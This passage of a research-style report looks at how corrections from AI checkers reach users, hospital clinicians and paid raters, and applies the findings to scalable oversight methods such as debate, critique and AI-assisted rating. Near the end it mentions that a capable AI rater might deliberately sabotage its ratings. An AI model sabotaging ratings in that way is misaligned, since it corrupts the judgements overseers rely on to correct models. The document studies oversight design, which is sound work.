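| Interrupt, for serious errors only | Seen | Hospital alerts, including randomized trials | Lost time and alarm fatigue |
| Give the right answer and the reason | Accepted, revised | Misinformation studies; chatbot users, for sources and explanations | Can persuade even when the checker is wrong |
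| Require a response | Seen | Hospital orders and one chatbot experiment | Effort, and delay when the user was right |
| Repeat the correction at the next use | Retained | Reminders about political fact-checks | The assistant must remember the error and spot the use |

### Holding the answer until the check is done

If an assistant shows nothing until the checker has finished, users never read the errors that the checker catches, so they have no wrong figure to unlearn and no correction notice to miss. But everyone has to wait, including the large majority whose answers were right. Suppose each check takes 40 seconds, 5% of answers are wrong and the checker catches 90% of those. Over 1,000 answers, users would wait an extra 11 hours in total and avoid 45 wrong answers, which is about 15 minutes of waiting for each. That wait is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film release dates.

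Short waits seem to do little harm. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 Americans three short writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds (6.09 and 6.11). The groups did not differ detectably in trust or in the number of prompts they sent. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7% described it as frustrating or otherwise unpleasant.

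These participants were paid to finish their tasks, so they had a reason to stay. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied people who were free to leave. Their main data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Delay made almost no difference where the typical wait was 40 seconds or less. Compared with the fastest tenth of conversations, visitors were 0.9 points less likely to ask a follow-up question where the typical wait was 55 seconds, and 3.6 points less likely where it was 111 seconds.

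The typical visitor waited 26 seconds for both answers to finish, so a 40-second check would bring the total to 66 seconds, beyond the point where people start to drop out. Even more people could drop out than this suggests, because these visitors could watch text appearing for much of the wait. In everyday ChatGPT use, where a typical reply took six seconds, Chen and colleagues found that even small delays made users less likely to continue. However, users who stop asking may have the answer they wanted.

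Held answers may also do worse if they appear all at once. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer when a visitor asked a question that the same model had already answered. It chose at random between showing the stored answer, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, and streaming a new one. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes (those that named a winner) when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared all at once.

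A checked answer that appears in one block could therefore seem less accurate to users than an unchecked answer that streams. The obvious remedy is to finish the check before streaming the text. The website's programmers had meant to show stored answers gradually, but a bug shortened the pauses, so the study can't show whether a readable pace would remove this effect. Most of the repeated questions were also short and common, such as what the capital of France is.

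Neither study justifies adding delay for its own sake. Chen and colleagues found that slower streamed answers did not get more votes. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, a summary of the experiment with 240 people, warns that users may trust slow systems too much, whether or not their answers are better. Even when the delay comes from a real check, if the checker misses a wrong dose, the wait may make that dose seem more carefully considered.

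Developers can shorten the wait for a correction by checking earlier. Many models now reason at length before writing the answer the user sees. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes checks that run during this reasoning. When a check fails, the software discards everything after the faulty step, tells the model what was wrong and lets it resume. The paper's method covers mathematical claims. Checking a drug dose this way would also require a reference source that the software could search quickly.

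### Correcting the answer where it stands

Once the answer is on the screen, the assistant can strike out "500 mg" and write "100 mg" beside it, so that anyone who rereads the answer sees the correction without opening a panel. If the edit were silent, a user who had already read the old figure would not learn that it was wrong. Marking the change also protects users from the checker's mistakes, because they can still see the original. If only a third of the checker's flags are right, silent edits could spoil two right answers for every wrong one they repair.

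The closest evidence on in-place corrections comes from hospital order forms. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, studied a Boston emergency department where staff often ordered a test that a colleague had already ordered. Software commonly interrupts the doctor about a duplicate after the order is complete. The Boston hospital instead put a red highlight around the checkbox of anything already ordered during the visit, so staff saw it before they chose.

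Duplicate laboratory orders fell by 49% and duplicate scans by 40%, after adjustment for how busy the department was and other factors. Duplicate drug orders, which were rare to begin with, did not change detectably. Horng and colleagues compared the years before and after the change, without a control group or a comparison with an interrupting alert. They counted an order as a duplicate only if someone later cancelled it, so the counts for both years omit duplicates that nobody noticed.

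Even a well-placed warning can become less effective over time. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul whose software showed drug warnings as a coloured line under the prescription as they typed. The line vanished if the doctor fixed the problem. Over 18 months, doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million warnings, towards the lower end of the range reported by other hospitals. But overrides began to rise more steeply after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The study did not assess which overrides were justified. Chatbot users would see far fewer warnings, so any similar decline might take much longer.

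Editing the answer doesn't help users who have stopped looking at it, and it doesn't change text they have already copied. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 90% of participants copied text from the chatbot at least once. Putting the correction only in a side panel may also carry a legal risk. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

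### Interrupting people and making them respond

A correction is most likely to be seen if it interrupts the user. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a randomized trial in which software suggested that clinicians screen certain patients for suicide risk. Clinicians whose work it interrupted decided to screen at 18 times the rate of those who got a suggestion that did not interrupt them. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that the share of sinusitis patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% after clinicians began receiving an interrupting alert. They took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it, so even a brief interruption can change a decision.

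Even brief alerts take up a lot of time when they are common. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose inpatient software interrupted staff 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours. That is an average of under five seconds per alert, hardly enough time to read one and reconsider a decision.

Hospitals distinguish a soft stop, which the doctor can dismiss, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts*, compared the two at one hospital. Doctors there were testing for the gut infection *C. difficile* in patients taking laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea. A hard stop lowered the hospital's recorded infection rate, but a soft stop did not, even though a specialist spent six months contacting doctors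 who had ignored it. However, the hospital counts infections from positive tests, so blocking tests would lower the recorded rate even if just as many patients were infected.

Blocking people can also cause harm when they have a good reason to proceed. Horng and colleagues describe a randomized trial of an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. The alert cut the odds of the two being prescribed together by 88%, but it delayed treatment for four patients, and the ethics board ended the trial early. A doctor quoted by Rice would keep hard stops extremely rare, for cases such as a drug dose that would kill any patient. By that standard, a fivefold error in a labetalol dose justifies at least an interruption, unlike a misspelt name.

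Requiring a response is milder than a complete block. The Cleveland Clinic first tried a pop-up against duplicate laboratory tests. According to Physician's Weekly, doctors rarely read it and often clicked through to their next task. The clinic then blocked same-day repeats of more than 1,200 tests unless the doctor called the laboratory and explained why the test was needed. Doctors called to override only 3% of the blocks, according to Horng and colleagues. The clinic saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the time doctors spent on the calls.

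The 3% does not prove that the other 97% of repeats were unnecessary, since some doctors may have given up a useful test to avoid a phone call. The call may not explain the whole effect, because the new block also displayed the earlier result if it was ready, which was often what the doctor needed.

Asking for a reason can work without a phone call. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* describes another medical centre, where doctors who tried to repeat a genetic test had to cancel the order or state why they wanted it. The alert prevented 99 repeats, and doctors overrode it seven times, in five cases because the test itself had changed. A person's inherited genes don't change, so nearly all of these warnings were right. The chatbot monitor that warned users about manipulation was right about two thirds of the time, and requiring a typed reply to it brought no detectable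 benefit. A developer should probably require a response only when the checker is very reliable and the error is serious. The prompt should also ask for something relevant, such as which dose the user is going to give, because pressing "OK" shows only that the user closed the window.

### Giving the right answer and the evidence for it

Many assistants carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a disclaimer and two alternatives on 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted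 in red or pink. The last group saw "implicit" advice, which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
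| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but highlighting and implicit answers seem to have done so mostly by making people warier of all the AI's advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, but not in the jar task, where none of the three improved it. Implicit answers also took much longer to use. On the logic questions, people across all groups gained more confidence when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose well.

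As with second opinions, general wariness does more harm as the AI gets better. If the AI were right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, and people reacted to highlighting as they did in the table, they would reject about 13 more right answers and only one more wrong one. Bo and colleagues also doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working, because users learn to ignore it. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while cues about where an AI tends to fail had more promising results. A notice that a particular figure is wrong is even more specific, so it should have less effect on trust in the rest of the answer.

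Misinformation research, especially the warehouse experiments, suggests that a correction notice should also give the right figure. *Approaches to developing and implementing a molecular diagnostics stewardship program* offers similar advice from hospital laboratory practice, recommending that a notice briefly explain why it appeared and make the better action easy to take.

However, giving reasons for a correction may also make people more likely to accept it when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and prepared AI answers, some with explanations and some with links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. If corrections work the same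 way, quoting a source, such as the relevant passage from a drug's leaflet, would let people catch a mistake that a fluent explanation would persuade them to accept.

Users can also check faster when they can interact with the evidence. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who explored an AI's reasoning as an interactive graph found the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read ordinary step-by-step text. The graph users were also about seven seconds faster per question.

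*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents that browse the web for a user. An agent may visit many pages before it answers a question such as which student apartment in Detroit is cheapest. HANSEL picks out the pages that the answer depended on, restores the agent's searches and filters, and highlights the relevant parts. If the agent searched in Highland Park by mistake, the user can change the location there and see the right results.

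Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a standard display of source links and agent steps for another four. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the standard display. More warnings are worth checking when each check takes less time. If a warning previously had to be right 32% of the time to justify a check, saving that much time would lower the threshold to 25%.

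When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference too small to show that HANSEL improved accuracy. Yet their confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Some participants only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without examining whether the steps were right. Zhang and colleagues suggest flagging the doubtful steps, and a checker's correction could be useful there.

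### Repeating the correction at the next use

If a correction reappears when the user needs the figure, the user doesn't have to remember it. The red highlight in Boston appeared whenever someone opened the order form, so nobody had to remember what a colleague had ordered. An assistant could likewise store the labetalol error and repeat the correction when the man next asks about the drug or copies the old passage. An AI agent could check for past corrections before it places an order.

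No study has tested whether reminding users of a correction works for AI answers. The best support is that reminders helped people retain political fact-checks for up to two weeks. To send reminders, the assistant would have to keep a record of the user's health questions, which some people won't want. It should stop reminding the user once they have used the right figure or rejected the correction, because doctors who had overridden a reminder once nearly always overrode its repeats.

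### The labetalol question under two designs

Suppose first that the assistant recognizes a question about a dose, tells the man it is checking a drug reference, and holds its answer until it has checked. After forty seconds, the answer appears with the right dose, 100 mg twice daily. He never sees the first draft, which had 500 mg. The main risk is that he tires of waiting and asks another assistant that doesn't check. If one person in twenty does that, 95% of the errors the checker catches still never reach the user.

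In the second design, the answer streams immediately with the wrong dose. Forty seconds later, the assistant strikes out "500 mg", writes "100 mg" next to it, and sounds an alert on his phone. The alert quotes the leaflet, tells him to call a pharmacist or doctor if his mother has already taken the higher dose, and stays on the screen until he confirms which dose he will give. If he asks about labetalol again, the correction reappears.

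The second design does worse even with generous guesses. Suppose the chances are 0.9 that he sees the notice, 0.8 that he then accepts it, 0.9 that he revises his plans and 0.9 that he still remembers the right figure at the next dose. If users act after 60 seconds on average, the chance that the notice arrives in time is 0.51, and the product of all five chances is about 0.30. But he can still correct the dose after counting out the tablets. If the deadline is when his mother swallows the first one, an hour later on average, the chance that the notice arrives in time rises to 0.99 and the product to 0.58.

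These numbers are invented, but the gap between the designs would remain even if they changed a lot. For doses, holding the answer looks better, and a developer could shorten the wait by streaming the general advice and holding back only the sentence that gives the dose. For film dates, a marked edit with no sound is probably enough.

The ranking can reverse when the checker is wrong. Suppose the assistant's draft gave the correct dose, 100 mg, and the checker changed it to 500 mg. The first design would show the man only the wrong figure, after a reassuring wait. The second would show him 100 mg crossed out with 500 mg beside it, and the disagreement would give him a reason to call the pharmacist before filling the pill box.

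## What this means for oversight in which AI helps people check AI

Companies that train AI models need people to judge the models' work, and some of that work is too long or too specialised for a person to judge alone. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science, which even an expert would struggle to assess directly. Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can judge such work, usually with help from other AI.

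The main methods differ in what the AI contributes. In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer and a person decides whether the answer is good. In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In AI-assisted rating, a person scores an answer with a tool that may supply search results, quotations or its own verdict. Researchers often compare these methods with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

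With any of these methods, the judge may already have a view of the answer when the AI's help arrives, which would put them in much the same position as the man with the pill box.

### Three places where a correction can land

Suppose the company behind the man's assistant pays a rater to mark its answers right or wrong, and the rater marks "500 mg twice daily" as right. A checker later finds the error. The correction could go to the rater, who approved the answer, to the man, who has read it and perhaps acted on it, or to the company's database, which stores the rater's verdict as a label for training the next model.

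The rater and the man both have to see the correction and believe it, and even then either may keep reasoning from the wrong dose (the continued influence effect). The label is easier to correct because software can change it from "right" to "wrong" without persuading anyone, at any time before training starts, which may be weeks away. But if the company's rules require the rater to approve the change, correcting the label also depends on persuading the rater.

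Correcting a wrong label is not enough once training has begun. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that companies struggle to collect human judgements in real time during training, so they use a fixed reward model, a program that scores the assistant's answers in place of people. Both the reward model and the assistant may have learned from the wrong label, and the company would have to retrain them to remove its effect. One wrong label among a million probably matters little, but it might matter a lot if a hundred raters make the same mistake about drug doses.

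Approving a wrong answer also does more harm than rejecting a right one. The first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A company that can't recheck every label should therefore probably start with the answers its raters approved.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

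*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can catch a model's mistakes when they know its answer. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave their own answer and the probability that it was right, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and revised that probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right.

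After the chat, participants assigned the model's answer a probability of 81%, up from 53%. Their accuracy rose only to 71%, so on average they would have done better to copy the model's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

Moving towards the model's answer was reasonable in itself. Someone who knows no Lojban and consults a source that is right three times in four should end up about 75% sure of its answer. But participants could not tell well enough when the model was wrong. They moved towards its wrong answers too, though less than towards its right ones, and they answered correctly in only 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies.

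Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but this difference could be due to chance.

The opposing arguments made little difference overall because the model was wrong on only one question in four. A gain of 16 percentage points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by four points, and about 380 answers per group were too few to detect such a small change reliably. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same gain would add less than one point. Overall accuracy may therefore understate the value of opposing arguments where a rare error could do great harm, as with drug doses.

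The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave a second probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final one. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to investigate when checking its answer.

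Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The list may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert's research.

The participants' research was in effect a late check on an answer they had already read. On average, it made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This was also true in the study's second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Someone who confirmed one minor claim in the answer may have taken that as support for its conclusion.

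The study can't rule out that misleading web pages had the same effect. The nearest comparison is a group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, so reading GPT-4's answer first brought no obvious benefit. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 other participants, though two scored lower than nearly all of them.

In a more encouraging experiment from 2022, people and a model working together outperformed either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found signs that, on factual questions, people answered from their own knowledge when they could and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. Looking for contradictions, which worked for some participants in the first study, may also fail against newer models that make fewer and more consistent mistakes.

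### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The help came from an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The main results concern the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the checker was least confident. On these, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. An average of 72 people took part in each version.

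The table shows how six of the nine kinds of help changed raters' accuracy, compared with no help.

| What raters saw | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear difference |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence level | Better | Worse |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear difference |
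| Search results alone | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Debate (two full cases for opposite verdicts) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Raters relied too much on the AI checker when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning and quotations or its confidence level. When the verdict was wrong, these raters did worse than people with no help. Explanations had the same drawback in Kim and colleagues' experiment with chatbot answers.

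Showing raters quotations and search results, with no reasoning or verdict, raised their overall accuracy to 73.3%. This was the only one of nine kinds of help that detectably improved accuracy. The evidence is not strong, because even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one result this striking. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the same help made no detectable difference. In that round, the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence level, made them less accurate.

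Raters who saw a debate or bare search results stayed close to their unaided accuracy, whether the checker was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored this material. The debate version had about twice as much text as the next longest version, and the checker had no training in arguing for both sides. If raters skipped the text, the experiment shows little about how well debate works on people who read it, and debate avoided over-reliance here only because raters didn't read it.

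### Judging critiques instead of answers

A person who can't judge a difficult answer might still be able to judge a criticism of it, because the criticism points to the steps that matter. Wen and colleagues tested this idea with 32 annotators and five tasks of 64 multiple-choice questions each. In the first stage, annotators answered the questions themselves. In the second, they read two earlier answers to a question, wrote a critique and chose an answer. In the third, they also read two of those critiques before choosing.

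On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then 90.6%. On English reading, it rose from 49.1% to 58.1% and then 60.9%. These figures measure how often annotators chose the right answer to the original question, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people judge critiques.

People at the later stages could also draw on other people's work. A fairer baseline is a majority vote among second-stage critiques that takes the same total effort, which scored 86.6% on mathematics and 60.8% on English. In four of the five tasks, the third stage beat that vote by fewer than two questions out of 64, or not at all. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining several people's work, and the extra layer of critique adds little.

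The same annotators then judged the answers and critiques of two Qwen models on harder questions. In ten of twelve comparisons, they were right more often than the AI outputs from the previous stage, though by no more than 8.6 percentage points. On a test for English majors, people were right 34.4% of the time unaided and 67.2% after reading two answers from the larger model, but those answers were right 65.6% of the time.

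Adding more levels of critique did not consistently help. With the larger model, accuracy on the English test fell from 67.2% to 64.1% and then rose to 71.9%, while accuracy on mathematics rose from 68.8% to 70.3% and then fell to 65.6%. With only 64 questions, much of this variation may be noise. AI models acting as judges gained little from critiques and had particular trouble when both earlier answers were wrong. In those cases, one of them, Qwen2.5 14B, found the right answer about 1% of the time. These were small models, now well behind the best ones.

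Reading the same critique may also make judges agree more than they should. In a very small feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish an effect, but a company that sends one critique to four raters should not treat their ratings as four independent opinions.

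### Debate after the judge has taken a side

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report better results for debate. Their human experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific or technological topics. Before receiving any help, each person chose between two statements and rated their confidence. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. People in the main debate condition then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

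Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was the right one about half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These changes are hard to compare because the debate group started below 50% on a two-way choice, so it would have improved even by guessing again. The debate group finished about nine points above the adviser group, but with roughly 100 people per condition, that gap could be due to chance.

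The length of the debates may explain why they helped here and not at Google DeepMind. Each debater had three turns of up to about 100 words. The judges also started with their own beliefs and had not read an answer from a model they knew to be usually right, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate can overcome the deference that Recchia and colleagues found.

Groups of judges were more accurate than single judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' choices and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

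Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. To learn when such judges benefit, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on coding or logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

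Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs, where judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked less for itself once it had the critic's opinion. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without the critic, but in 16% to 31% with it.

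Elasky and colleagues describe these two results as "failures to use the signal, not failures to receive it". People who read a correction and carry on as before also receive the signal without using it. But the critics in these pairs also had little useful to add, and five pairs are too few to tell whether weak critics or inattentive judges explain the results.

### Corrections to an answer that has since changed

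When an answer keeps changing, a late correction may apply to a version that no longer exists. Itkin (2026) studied this problem in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using groups of language model agents that revise their answers in rounds. The study had no human participants.

In a simplified form of Itkin's model, each round's correction removes a fixed share of an earlier error:

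e(t+1) = e(t) − α × e(t − d)

where e(t) is the error in round t, α is the strength of the correction and d is how many rounds out of date it is. Suppose an estimate starts 100 too high and α is 0.5. With no delay, the error falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. With a delay of five rounds, the correction keeps subtracting 50 after the error has gone, and the estimate ends up 225 too low before it turns back. With that delay, the error dies away only if α is below about 0.285.

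In one experiment, agents were told to follow such corrections, which software calculated from the true answers to eight numerical questions. Errors clearly varied more at the longer delay in five of the six models tested, and about five times as much in one. This mainly shows that the models followed the correction rule they were given. The other experiment was closer to ordinary fact-checking, with 400 questions and an AI verifier that saw either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier. The delay's effect on how much errors varied was unclear, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

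People may respond quite differently, but the arithmetic is a reason for any late correction to give the right value, as a precaution, instead of the change needed. If the man has already corrected the dose to 100 mg, a notice giving 100 mg as the right dose does no harm, but a notice to cut the dose to a fifth would lead him to give 20 mg.

### Designing the judge's task

Researchers have partly tested whether it helps to record a judge's view before showing any AI output. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice. But participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded a view first and still moved towards the model's wrong answers, so this step isn't enough by itself. The idea that it would help with late corrections is an inference. A recorded view does at least let a company tell whether a correction changed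 the judge's mind or the judge already agreed with it.

Google DeepMind tested showing evidence without a verdict, with mixed results. The experiment did not vary the order of evidence and verdict, so the advice to show the evidence first is an inference from those results. A rater who has read the drug's leaflet might form an independent view before seeing the checker's conclusion, though the conclusion could still override it. This advice suits paid raters better than end users. The man with the pill box needs to see "100 mg, not 500 mg" at once, even if that makes him less likely to examine the evidence.

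Another inference is that companies should measure how often people act on corrections, as well as how often checkers detect errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) defines effective oversight as both detecting a system's errors and intervening appropriately. Suppose a checker finds 90 of 100 wrong answers and raters act on 40% of its correct warnings, fixing 36 answers. Improving the checker to find 99 would raise the total only to about 40, while getting raters to act on 80% of the original warnings would raise it to 72. A company could measure how often raters act on correct warnings by planting answers it knows are wrong. It should also count the right answers that raters make wrong after false warnings.

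Raters need to know which part of this work is theirs. Faas and colleagues held workshops with 12 people who had graded in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. In all four groups, people began by regrading the answers themselves, which they found inefficient. One group then designed an interface that separated finding errors from fixing them. Nobody tested whether that design worked better, but it would let a company count the errors raters find separately from the errors they fix.

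### If the checker is better than the judge

As checkers improve, how people respond to them may matter less, because software can apply a good checker's verdicts directly. Some of the evidence supports this objection. Recchia and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the models they were judging. Google DeepMind's checker judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. A company might reasonably let such a checker overrule its raters most of the time on stored labels about routine facts.

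Even so, people improved on the checker where its confidence was lowest. When software accepted the checker's high-confidence verdicts and sent the other 280 sentences to people who had search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, or 87 errors per thousand sentences instead of 123. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

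Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved: human values change, and a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Changing values matter little for a question such as the dose of labetalol, but the possibility of sabotage is a reason not to let a checker be the only judge of its own accuracy. Human judgements are a safeguard, but a weak one if people have already read the checker's verdict and shifted towards it. Weaker AI judges are not a dependable substitute for people, because they have had mixed results with debate.

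The objection is strongest when nobody has yet trained on the labels or read the answers. Once the man has read "500 mg", even a perfect checker can help only if he sees the correction and acts on it in time.
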